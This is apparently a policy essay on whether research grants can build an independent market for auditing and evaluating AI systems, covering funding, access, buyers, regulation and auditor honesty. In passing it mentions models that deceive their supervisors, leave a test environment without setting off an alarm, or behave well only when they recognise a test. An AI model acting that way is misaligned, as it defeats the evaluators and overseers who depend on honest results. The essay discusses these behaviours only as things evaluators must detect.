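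Six companies have promised the White House they will hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Desai points out that the underlying accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit. Her company would benefit from stricter requirements, but she is right that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigor. A careful firm may then lose the job to a cheaper one, even with a research grant.

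Skills are scarce because the work combines machine learning, law, risk management and knowledge of the customer's industry. British firms told the government that they train auditors themselves because existing courses are expensive or teach little of practical use. Small firms find it especially hard to attract and keep staff.

Companies and nonprofits that assess frontier AI have to hire the same people as the developers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, explains in an online post that METR has to assess increasingly complex arguments about how developers train their models and make them safe. It therefore needs researchers who might otherwise work at those companies, and has to pay enough to attract them. Money helps with this problem, but a first SBIR award of about $300,000 probably wouldn't pay for one senior researcher for a year at a leading developer's rates.

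*Access* is the barrier that grants can do least to remove. Depending on the job, an assurer may need only a developer's documents, or it may need training data, the model's parameters and records of how staff monitor the model. Developers may refuse to share these because they want to protect trade secrets, avoid delaying a product or prevent a leak that could make the system less secure. A grant can pay for staff to examine more models, but the firm still needs permission to examine them.

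Even METR depends on this permission. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The following month, six METR employees began working in Anthropic's offices with its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This access is unusually good, but Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Amodei's promise doesn't remove the second problem, and it covers one evaluator at one company, so a new startup can't expect the same treatment.

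Newcomers have a similar problem in British policing. Officials told Karner and colleagues that they can't describe sensitive needs to the whole market, so they keep returning to a few companies that already have security clearance.

Developers and outside assurance firms also rarely do joint research. The firms often can't see what developers are working on, so they struggle to prepare tests for the next generation of models. The government acknowledges in the roadmap that innovation needs funding and that market incentives to invest in it are "weak". It plans to spend £11 million on new assurance methods.

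Economists would expect weak incentives here. *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, a summary by Frontier Economics, the consultancy that produced DSIT's market estimates, lists positive externalities among the market's failures and suggests five remedies, including support for research. The methane company creates the same spillovers, but secrecy is a worse solution for an assurance firm. If the firm publishes a way to tell when a model is deceiving its users, every developer can use it for free, but outsiders can't check whether the method works if the firm keeps it secret.

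### Where private money has gone

The strongest argument against broad grants is how much investors already spend on AI security. HiddenLayer, an Austin company that protects AI systems while they run, raised $100 million in September 2026, according to Arghire's *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* (2026). The table also includes two British companies from DSIT's *AI and Software Cyber Security Market Analysis*, and METR's share of a $38 million donation for testing dangerous capabilities, from METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

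| Organization | Main work | Reported funding |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer | Protecting AI systems in use | $100 million in one round, 2026 |
| AIR Security | Firewall for AI agents | $50 million by its public launch, 2026 |
| Harmonic Security | Protecting businesses that use AI | £20 million by 2024 |
| Mindgard | AI security, spun out of Lancaster University | Over £9 million by 2024 |
| Irregular | Security tests for frontier developers | Raising money at a $1.5 billion valuation, 2026 |
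| METR | Tests for dangerous capabilities | About $17 million in donations, 2024 |

AIR Security had $50 million before it was widely known, about 155 times the largest Phase I award that SBIR normally allows. A government grant to a company like this would almost certainly pay for work that investors would have funded anyway.

But these examples come mostly from news reports, which rarely cover companies that fail to raise money. DSIT's analysis is more useful because it tried to find every firm. It identified 66 that secure AI systems in the UK, of which 14 do nothing else. Those 14 have a median of 16 UK staff. Half of them raised outside investment between 2019 and 2024, totalling £82 million, and over a third of that went to Harmonic Security and Mindgard.

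The other seven specialists had raised nothing. Some may not have wanted investors, others may have had weak products, and a few may have been good companies that investors overlooked, the kind that first grants are meant to identify. The data are also nearly two years old. *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)* (Alspach, 2026) reports that by July 2026 demand for AI security was surging and startups were raising large new rounds. Companies that struggled to find investors in 2024 may find them more easily now.

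Companies buy AI security products because they suffer when security fails. A bank whose AI agent leaks account details will lose customers and pay fines, so it has a good reason to buy a firewall. It has much less reason to pay for a study of whether future models will deceive the people who supervise them.

Irregular shows that this distinction differs from the one between ordinary and frontier testing. It tests frontier models, and investors seem to find it very attractive. This may be because it can sell much of what it learns as cybersecurity, which was already a large industry. A company that studied only deception would have no comparable industry to sell to, and it is hard to find such a company that has raised nearly as much as Irregular.

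METR relies on donations. To stay independent, it hasn't accepted payment from frontier developers for running evaluations. METR says on its website that it also doesn't accept donations from those developers' employees. Its funding shows that donors will pay for tests of dangerous capabilities, and perhaps that an organization that refuses developers' money has few other options. It doesn't show whether investors would fund such work, because METR hasn't asked them to.

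There is some evidence of a funding shortage. SMF, a London think tank, concluded in 2024 that most AI assurance technologies needed investment in research before they could operate at scale. Karner and colleagues, who interviewed 15 officials and suppliers, list a lack of long-term funding among the limits on supply in defense and security. We can't infer much about small first grants from either finding, though. SMF's category is broad and includes security products that investors have since funded heavily. A lack of long-term funding is also a reason to offer steady contracts, which a nine-month award can't replace.

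### Which firms a first grant could change

First awards from the Department of Energy helped young companies most, and they had a larger effect when venture capital was scarce. Both results suggest that a program for AI assurance should avoid companies that investors are already competing to fund. That would exclude many sellers of firewalls, monitoring software and other security products for businesses. An exception might be a very young firm with an unusual idea and no investors, but reviewers would need a way to recognize it.

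Compliance vendors and auditors are also poor candidates for grants for most of their work. They need customers and recognized standards more than prototypes, and SBIR wouldn't pay for routine audits. A grant could still help one of them create a new test for a group that existing tests ignore, such as the test for caste bias in India. Most of the cost of such a test comes up front, and a small firm would have trouble recovering it from its first client.

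A first award would be too small to matter much to METR and similar nonprofits. It would equal less than 2% of the donation METR received in 2024, and SBIR excludes nonprofits anyway. These groups need funding for several years of salaries and dependable access to models.

That leaves small for-profit firms that are developing new ways to measure AI systems and can begin without a developer's permission. Suppose a four-person company wants to build a test for deception. It could download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, train it to lie about one subject, and check whether the test detects the lies without being given the subject. This would take skilled people and computing time, and the result might convince a customer or a later funder that the method works. Few investors would fund the work at that stage, because the company would have no obvious way to make money from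 it.

Companies that make access safer are another good prospect. The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, have tried out secure enclaves. These protected computing environments could let an evaluator test a model without seeing its parameters or revealing the test questions to the developer. A small firm could use a grant to make such a system cheaper or easier to check. Developers would then lose one of their better reasons for refusing access, though they could still refuse.

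Even for these firms, the benefits could be smaller than the Department of Energy's average, because software companies there gained less than hardware companies. The expensive part of developing an AI test is finding out whether a test that works on a deliberately flawed open model also works on a frontier model, and the company can do that only if a developer lets it run the test.

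## Who would buy from these firms once the grants end?

Even if a developer lets the four-person company run its deception test, someone has to pay for each run. SBIR money can pay for inventing the test, but in Phase III the company must depend on sales. Firms that test ordinary AI tools could plausibly sell to the businesses that use those tools, and perhaps to those businesses' insurers. Firms that test frontier models have only a handful of possible private customers, the models' developers, and most of the relevant laws let those developers check themselves. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors, but the promise is voluntary and leaves most of the auditors' job undefined.

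A rough budget shows why the number of customers matters. Suppose the company grows to six people, costs $1.5 million a year to run and charges $100,000 per test (both dollar figures are invented). It would need 15 paid tests a year to cover its costs. That isn't many if thousands of businesses might buy, but if only six developers would, each would have to order two or three a year from this one firm, and a larger grant would only delay the need for those orders.

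### What developers would pay for

Developers have some reasons to buy testing voluntarily. An outside firm may find a flaw before customers or criminals do, and Irregular already sells security tests to four of the largest developers. Public pressure may also encourage developers to buy. In a September 2026 poll cited in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.

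Private evaluations are much easier to sell than published ones, though, because a developer that publishes a critical report looks worse than a rival that never commissioned one. Panelists at Fathom's congressional briefing similarly complained that existing incentives discourage companies from taking part in evaluations, being open about them and investing in them.

Developers can also do the work themselves. Once the small company has published its deception test, it has little left to sell them except its independence. A developer will pay for that only if a customer, insurer, investor or government insists on it.

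### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers in the two-page document. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls, and have an independent board committee oversee it all. The accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

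The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on a schedule. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

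It isn't clear what the auditors are supposed to do. Under the accord they assess whether a company's controls work, but under the December statement companies would hire them "to monitor model safety". These are different jobs. Suppose a developer has an alarm that goes off when a model tries to leave its test environment. An accounting firm could confirm that the alarm exists and that staff responded each time it went off. Finding out whether a model can leave without setting off the alarm takes people who can attack the model, as METR or Irregular might. If the job is to assess controls, most of the money could go to firms that already audit corporate controls, but if it is to monitor model safety, more would go to technical specialists.

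Each company apparently chooses its own auditor. Desai warns that a developer could agree on a narrow scope with an auditor and get a favorable report that customers mistake for a broad endorsement. Politics may also affect the choice. Curi reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with AI risk among other things. A developer that wants to avoid this dispute could hire a large accounting firm or contractor instead of a startup.

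The companies also have to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards, which they will write themselves, so an auditor may have to agree a price and scope without knowing what it will check. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls should cover, set a date for finishing an audit or attached a clear penalty to missing a deadline. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding".

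Early reports of the schedule named no auditor for any of the six companies. Anthropic might argue that its arrangement with METR already meets the pledge. If so, it would satisfy the accord without creating revenue for an assurance firm, because METR doesn't accept payment from frontier developers for evaluations.

So the accord may produce six large contracts or six small ones, and an investor would be unwise to value a startup on the assumption that it will win one. The accord could matter more later, because the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. A firm that had already audited a frontier developer would then have a big advantage over newcomers.

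### What the law requires

A legal duty to evaluate an AI system creates business for outside firms only if the company isn't allowed to do the evaluation itself, and most of the main laws do allow this.

The European Union's AI Act treats uses such as hiring and credit scoring as "high-risk". A company that sells a high-risk system must assess it against the Act's requirements, but for most of these uses it does so itself, without an outside assessor. The main exception is biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition. Their makers must use a "notified body", an outside assessor approved by a national authority, unless they have applied official European standards. AI that forms part of a medical device or similar product needs an outside assessment where the law on that product already requires one. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for many of these duties, but in November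 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027.

The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55 requires their developers to evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, but developers can use their own staff. The Commission may also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it.

The EU's code of practice for these models goes further by requiring signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. Signatories can skip this if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. Signing is voluntary, and developers who sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act.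 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, while Meta refused.

The second exception gives the best legal argument for grants. If few firms are qualified, a developer can truthfully report that it could not find one and carry on without an outside test. Each additional qualified firm makes this exception harder to use, so a larger supply of evaluators would increase the demand for them.

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer can comply by disclosing that it barely used any. An earlier California bill would have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. As amended, New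 York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, closely follows SB 53 and doesn't require an outside audit either.

| Rule | What it covers | Must a third party do the check? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Most high-risk uses, such as hiring | No, the provider checks itself |
| EU AI Act | Biometric systems | Yes, unless the provider has applied official standards |
| EU AI Act | AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Yes, where product law already requires it |
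| EU AI Act | The most capable general-purpose models | No, though the Commission may send experts |
| EU code of practice | The same models, if the developer signs | Yes, with two exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | No, but they must disclose their use of third parties |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Automated hiring tools | Yes, every year |
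| White House accord | Six companies | Yes, but the pledge is voluntary |

Even a clear legal duty to hire an outside auditor may not create many customers. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others probably didn't use such tools, and the law lets employers judge whether a tool plays a large enough part in their decisions to count. Outsiders can't easily tell these employers from those breaking the law. A startup that had based its sales forecast on the number of large employers in New York would have greatly overestimated its sales.

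Congress has not yet required frontier developers to hire outside evaluators. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes two proposals from June 2026, OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Earlier bills differ on who should do the testing. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers to join a testing program run by the Department of Energy. This would mainly create work for the government and its contractors. The VET AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators. These would help customers recognize a good assurer but would not require anyone to hire one.

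### Companies that deploy AI

A hospital that buys an AI tool for reading scans has a strong reason to check that the tool works on its own patients. Missed tumors can kill patients and lead to lawsuits, and the hospital can't fully rely on tests the vendor ran elsewhere. Thousands of organizations are in a similar position, which makes them a much better customer base than six frontier developers.

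There are signs that these customers are becoming more interested. At Fathom's briefing in December 2025, Gemma Galdon Clavell, who runs the auditing company Eticas, said demand had grown over the past year because companies had realized nobody was going to tell them what to do. She sells audits, so this is weak evidence about the whole market.

Deployers also have a reason to wait for someone else to pay for testing. If one hospital spends $100,000 to test a popular tool, 200 others can use the result for free. The vendor could instead pay for a single assessment and show it to every customer. SOC 2 reports on data security work roughly this way. US law doesn't generally require them, but many large customers won't sign a contract with a software company that lacks one. Customers could come to demand similar reports for AI agents, although the assurer would then be paid by the company it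 checks.

These buyers would pay for tests of accuracy, bias, privacy and security in particular products, but probably not for research on deception by future models.

### Insurers

Insurers have paid for safety testing before. In 1894, fire insurers supported William Merrill in starting the Chicago laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. It tested electrical products that might start fires, and the insurers gained because preventing fires reduced the claims they had to pay.

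An AI insurer should pay for a test if the test reduces expected claims by more than it costs:

(*p*₀ − *p*₁)*L* > *t*.

Here *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of a claim without and with the test, *L* is the insurer's payout on a claim, and *t* is the price of the test. Suppose a policy covers a customer-service agent for up to $5 million, and testing the agent and fixing the problems found lowers the chance of a full claim from 3% to 2%. The insurer saves $50,000 on average, so a $30,000 test is worth buying, or worth requiring the customer to buy.

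The same calculation shows why insurers won't pay enough for tests of catastrophic risks. Suppose a test of a frontier model lowers the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in 10,000. That reduction is worth $1 million to society, but an insurer with a $5 million policy limit saves only $500, because other people bear the rest of the loss.

Insurers also need to know *p*₀ and *p*₁, but there isn't much claims history for AI agents, so they may find it easier to exclude the risk than to measure it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. AIUC instead offers insurance for AI agents alongside its certification. If companies that pass its tests file fewer claims, other insurers will have a reason to buy testing too. Showing this would take several years of data, longer than most small firms can wait without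 revenue.

### Can the government be the customer?

When private customers won't pay for evaluations that benefit the public, the government can buy them directly or make outside assessment a condition of selling to federal agencies. Under FedRAMP, the federal security program for cloud services, companies have generally had to hire an accredited outside assessor before agencies would use their services. A similar rule for AI could create many private contracts at little direct cost to the government. It would cover only companies that want federal business, but this includes most of the large developers.

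So far, the US government has mostly tested frontier models itself rather than buying tests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) "will conduct pre-deployment evaluations", according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). In May 2026 the department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). These evaluations may compete with private assurers, since a developer with a government evaluation has less reason to pay for another. But CAISI could also become a valuable customer if it bought new tests from small firms instead of building them all itself.

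Belenzon and Cioaca's *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research* (2021) examined federal contracts with publicly traded US companies. It found that research contracts led companies to do more research of their own when they could expect the government to buy the resulting products later. Wallsten, by contrast, found that listed companies cut their own research when they won SBIR awards. The two findings can be consistent, because a company has little reason to add its own money to an award if it doesn't expect a sale to follow.

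For example, suppose the company has finished its grant and must spend another $500,000 to turn its deception test into a dependable service, which would bring in $2 million if it found a buyer. If the chance of finding one is 10%, its expected revenue is only $200,000 and it should stop. If CAISI has credibly said that it will buy a test that works, and this raises the chance to 50%, expected revenue is $1 million and the company should go ahead. CAISI's statement would change the company's decision before the government had spent anything on the test.

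It's unclear how far Belenzon and Cioaca's result applies to companies this small. A listed company can pay for research out of its profits while it waits for an order, but a startup has to persuade an investor that the order will come.

Some SBIR agencies buy the technology they fund, and others don't. The Department of Energy generally doesn't, yet its first-stage awards about doubled companies' chances of raising venture capital. It could rely on other buyers because power companies, manufacturers and homeowners already spend huge sums on energy. An agency that funded AI tests for hospitals or banks might be able to do the same if those customers were willing to pay for the tests.

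The Department of Defense can buy what it funds, and Air Force Open awards led to more defense contracts and more venture funding. Conventional awards did not produce these gains, even though the winners had the same potential buyer, so a firm needs a buyer who wants its particular product, not just a funder with a purchasing budget. The department would probably want to know whether an AI system that analyzes drone footage can be fooled, and could buy such tests for years. It has less obvious reason to keep paying for tests of whether a commercial chatbot deceives the public. Before making its first award for that work, a grant program would need to find an agency willing to buy the results.

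## Can grants keep an evaluator independent of AI developers?

A grant can keep an evaluator independent of AI developers for about as long as the money lasts. It pays for a firm's first tests, but the firm must later support itself on fees, and for frontier AI those fees will most likely come from the developers it evaluates. The best experiment on this conflict, with pollution auditors in India, found that auditors reported far more honestly when someone other than the companies they audited chose them, paid them and checked their work, none of which a research grant arranges.

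### Why an honest report can cost money

A developer that dislikes a report can hire a different firm next year. Suppose that honest criticism raises the chance of losing the client by *q*, and that the client's future fees are worth *F*. If the firm softens the report instead, there is a chance *s* that somebody finds out, which would cost the firm *L*. A firm that cared only about money would soften the report when

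*qF* > *sL*.

Suppose three developers each pay the firm $500,000 a year for four years, so each client is worth $2 million and the whole business $6 million (all these numbers are invented). If criticizing a client raises the chance of losing it by 30 percentage points, an honest report costs the firm $600,000 on average. If a softened report has a 5% chance of being discovered and ruining the firm, it costs only $300,000 on average. Honesty would be cheaper than softening if the firm had 30 clients worth $200,000 each, because an honest report would then cost $60,000 on average. It would also be cheaper with three clients if the chance of discovery rose to 20%.

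Real evaluators probably aren't this calculating, but they may agree to a narrower test or gentler wording without thinking of it as dishonest. Refusing fees doesn't remove all the pressure. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper led by AVERI, that evaluators also need developers' goodwill to get access to the next model.

### The Gujarat experiment

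Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollution. At a typical textile plant this work cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800), but factories paid 24,000 on average, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings.

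*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the state regulator, that changed this system for a random half of 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. The experiment assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

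| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A lottery |
| Average payment per audit | 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for dust from their boilers, but the back-checks found that only 41% did. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

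Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the reformed system than at other plants. This is strong evidence that the reforms changed auditors' behavior and didn't just attract more honest auditors.

The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants under the reformed audit system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, a cut that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. Nearly all of the cut came from the worst polluters, which the regulator punishes most severely, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This result is less certain than the one for auditors because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants. Capping their extreme readings shrinks the effect by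 a third to nearly a half.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They can't say which of the changes mattered most, because they introduced them together. But reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that accuracy pay had a separate effect. Higher fees alone would probably have done little, since auditors could have pocketed the extra money.

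Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015, and 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that it adopted predetermined fees too. J-PAL, whose affiliated researchers ran the experiment, describes the new system without mentioning back-checks and gives no figures on audit accuracy since the change. The evidence therefore covers two years of the full package, not the system the state runs now.

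### How much of this would work for AI?

Duflo and colleagues believe that auditors have poor incentives to tell the truth in every third-party audit market, but caution that their results may not apply to other industries.

Back-checks may be the easiest part to copy. A factory's emissions change from week to week, but a developer can save the exact model that an evaluator tested. A second evaluator with the same access could then repeat the work, which Brundage and colleagues suggest as a way to inspect auditors. This would catch an evaluator that invented or softened its results, but not a bad test, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test could pass both evaluations. The colleges in Gujarat didn't have this problem because the method for measuring dust was already standard.

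Random assignment would be harder. In the experiment's first year, Gujarat had 42 audit firms certified to audit this class of plant. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialized nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. These organizations also focus on different risks, such as deception at Apollo Research and biological risks at SecureBio, so a lottery would need at least two or three qualified evaluators for each kind of risk. Evaluators also take time to learn how a developer works, so an assignment might have to last several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest something similar for financial audits.

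Grants could help by increasing the number of evaluators, but only if someone other than the developer chooses among them. Gujarat already had dozens of competing auditors, and competition had pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing it properly. If developers keep choosing their own evaluators, funding more of them could make it easier to find a lenient one.

It's also unclear who would run the lottery. Gujarat had a regulator that could order a utility to cut a plant's power, so plants had good reason to clean up once the regulator was getting accurate reports. No US law gives an agency the job of assigning evaluators to frontier developers, and each company apparently picks its own under the White House accord.

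### What a grant changes, and for how long

During its first award, the four-person company with the deception test doesn't need to please any developer. It can study a failure that developers would rather not discuss, and it can publish what it finds. The government takes no shares, so the award doesn't bring in an owner with other interests.

That freedom can disappear within a year. Suppose the company receives $300,000 from a government grant and $100,000 from one developer, so the developer supplies a quarter of its income. If the grant ends and the company has found no other customers, the developer supplies all of it.

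In other kinds of auditing, according to Brundage and colleagues, a client counts as a threat to a firm's independence if it pays more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. A firm whose only clients were six frontier developers would exceed either limit, because at least one would have to pay a sixth or more of its fees (about 17%). Under a 10% limit, the six could supply at most 60% of the fees, and the firm would have to earn the rest elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher limit. Hospitals and banks would be useful customers, even if their tests were dull work, because their fees would let the firm afford to lose a developer.

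METR relies on donations and turns down fees from AI developers, but evaluators generally rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers. METR's approach is a poor fit for SBIR, which expects companies to support themselves through sales. A program that insists on sales may push frontier evaluators to take developers' fees.

A grant can also make a firm dependent on the government. A company hoping for a Phase II award might hesitate to criticize a developer whose products the funding agency uses. This risk is speculative, but Phase II comes when a small firm may have few other ways to pay its staff.

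### Should venture funding count as success?

Howell's studies treat venture funding as a sign that a grant worked. That makes sense for a company that sells methane sensors, because its investors gain when the sensors are accurate, but an evaluator's investors may not gain from accurate reports in the same way.

An investor could own shares in both an evaluator and a developer. Suppose it has $20 million in the evaluator and $2 billion in the developer. A report that lowers the developer's value by 1% costs the investor $20 million, as much as its entire stake in the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the developer they audit, but that rule wouldn't cover an investor with a seat on the evaluator's board. Their proposal that audit firms disclose their financial relationships might reveal such a conflict.

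Investors also want growth, and an evaluator of frontier models has to get much of it from a few large customers. Dina (2026), in *Schwartz*, reports that Alice, which red-teams models for Anthropic, Google and Cohere, raised $140 million in August 2026. The funding shows that investors expect Alice to grow, but not whether it could afford to lose one of those three customers.

The investors eventually need to sell their shares, and a developer may be the buyer. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo, a maker of tools for testing and red-teaming AI applications. OpenAI said more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used the tools, which it planned to build into its platform for AI agents. It also promised to keep developing Promptfoo's open-source software, so outsiders may not lose the tools. But customers can no longer get an independent check on OpenAI's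 agents from Promptfoo. Howell counted acquisition as a good outcome when studying Department of Energy grants, so a grant to Promptfoo would have succeeded by that standard.

Developers can also hire an evaluator's staff without buying the company. *Meta poaches top talent from Virtue AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in June that three founders of the AI security startup were joining Meta to stress-test its safety protocols. By October they had left, after only about three months there, and a Meta spokesperson said in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) that the arrangement hadn't worked out. Virtue AI had previously worked with Anthropic and OpenAI, both rivals of Meta, according to the Korean news report *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* (전, 2026).

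AI developers can also buy firms that aren't evaluators but whose technology would make evaluators' access safer. Anthropic bought Opaque Systems in October 2026, according to *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* (Kovacs, 2026). Opaque's technology lets AI systems use sensitive data while the hardware keeps the data protected, which is close to what an evaluator and a developer need when neither wants to reveal its secrets. Another deal may follow, since The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* describes early talks for OpenAI to buy Trail of Bits, which finds and fixes flaws in open-source software.

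Companies other than frontier developers also buy assurance startups. The software company Anaconda bought Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security and compliance tools, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026). *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Beacon bought the red-teaming firm Haize Labs to work on Beacon's 45 software companies. The Haize Labs sale creates no obvious conflict of interest involving a frontier developer, but it may leave fewer people to test frontier models, since Haize Labs was one of the specialists that tested developers' safeguards.

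These deals show that venture funding and acquisition are poor measures of success for a program meant to produce independent evaluators. They are not a reliable guide to how often evaluators get bought, because successful independent firms make less news. If sales of evaluators to developers were banned, investors would pay less for these companies because they would have fewer possible buyers.

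### AVERI's case for outside audits

Brundage told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that developers "kind of write their own rules" on outside testing. AVERI proposes that outside experts examine confidential information about a developer's models, security and decisions, and publish conclusions others can rely on. It thinks publishing all the information wouldn't work, because some details should stay secret and most readers couldn't interpret them.

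Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The first matches best current practice, in which an auditor has limited access and relies heavily on what the company says. The second requires more access and covers the whole company, and they want the leading developers to reach it soon. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this. The scale would make it harder for a developer to present a narrow test as a full audit, as long as customers know what the levels mean.

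AVERI doesn't do audits, so it isn't competing for this work. It had raised $7.5 million by January 2026, including donations from AIUC and from current and former employees of frontier developers. METR refuses donations from such employees. A think tank that doesn't judge particular companies can reasonably have a looser standard, but AIUC is a certifier and insurer, and it could gain business from AVERI's proposals.

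### Can accreditation and liability keep paid auditors honest?

Desai, whose company sells AI audits, argues that the White House accord leaves auditors unvetted, since it sets no rules on independence or conflicts of interest. The accord would allow a firm to help design a developer's safety controls and then judge whether they work. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties before they start, use defined criteria and face independent reviews of their work, with accreditation where appropriate.

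Others who know the assurance market well and earn their living from it think developers can safely pay their auditors if someone supervises the auditors. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN says people will always doubt an auditor paid by its client, so accreditors must make sure everyone follows the same rules. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, would set up accreditation first, because clients can't tell which firms are competent. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says pure independence is "nearly impossible" for now.

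Accreditation was not enough to keep auditors honest in Gujarat. They needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. They couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certificates for false reports. They misreported anyway, because almost nobody checked. In the inequality, the penalty *L* was large but the chance of discovery *s* was close to zero.

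Accreditation therefore needs regular inspections behind it. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that Congress created to oversee financial auditors after the Enron scandal. It would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from firms that do bad work. This looks like the most useful of their proposals because it raises the chance that bad work is discovered, as well as the penalty for it. But it wouldn't fully remove the conflict of interest, since American companies still choose and pay their financial auditors even with that board in place.

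Legal liability also raises the penalty for careless auditing, but only up to what the firm can pay. A six-person company that spends $1.5 million a year can't compensate the victims of a billion-dollar disaster, and once a lawsuit is large enough to bankrupt it, the threat of a larger one is no further deterrent. Insurance would help cover larger claims, and the insurer would have its own reason to check the firm's work. Brown wants specialist insurance for AI auditors, but Fathom notes that insurers have little basis for pricing it while nobody knows who is liable when an approved system causes harm.

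Too much liability could also drive away the auditors the public most needs. Brundage and colleagues warn that small firms may decline to examine the riskiest systems, or may fear that a developer will sue them over honest criticism. They recommend legal protection for evaluators who follow good practice, as long as the auditor, the developer, or both remain responsible for any harm.

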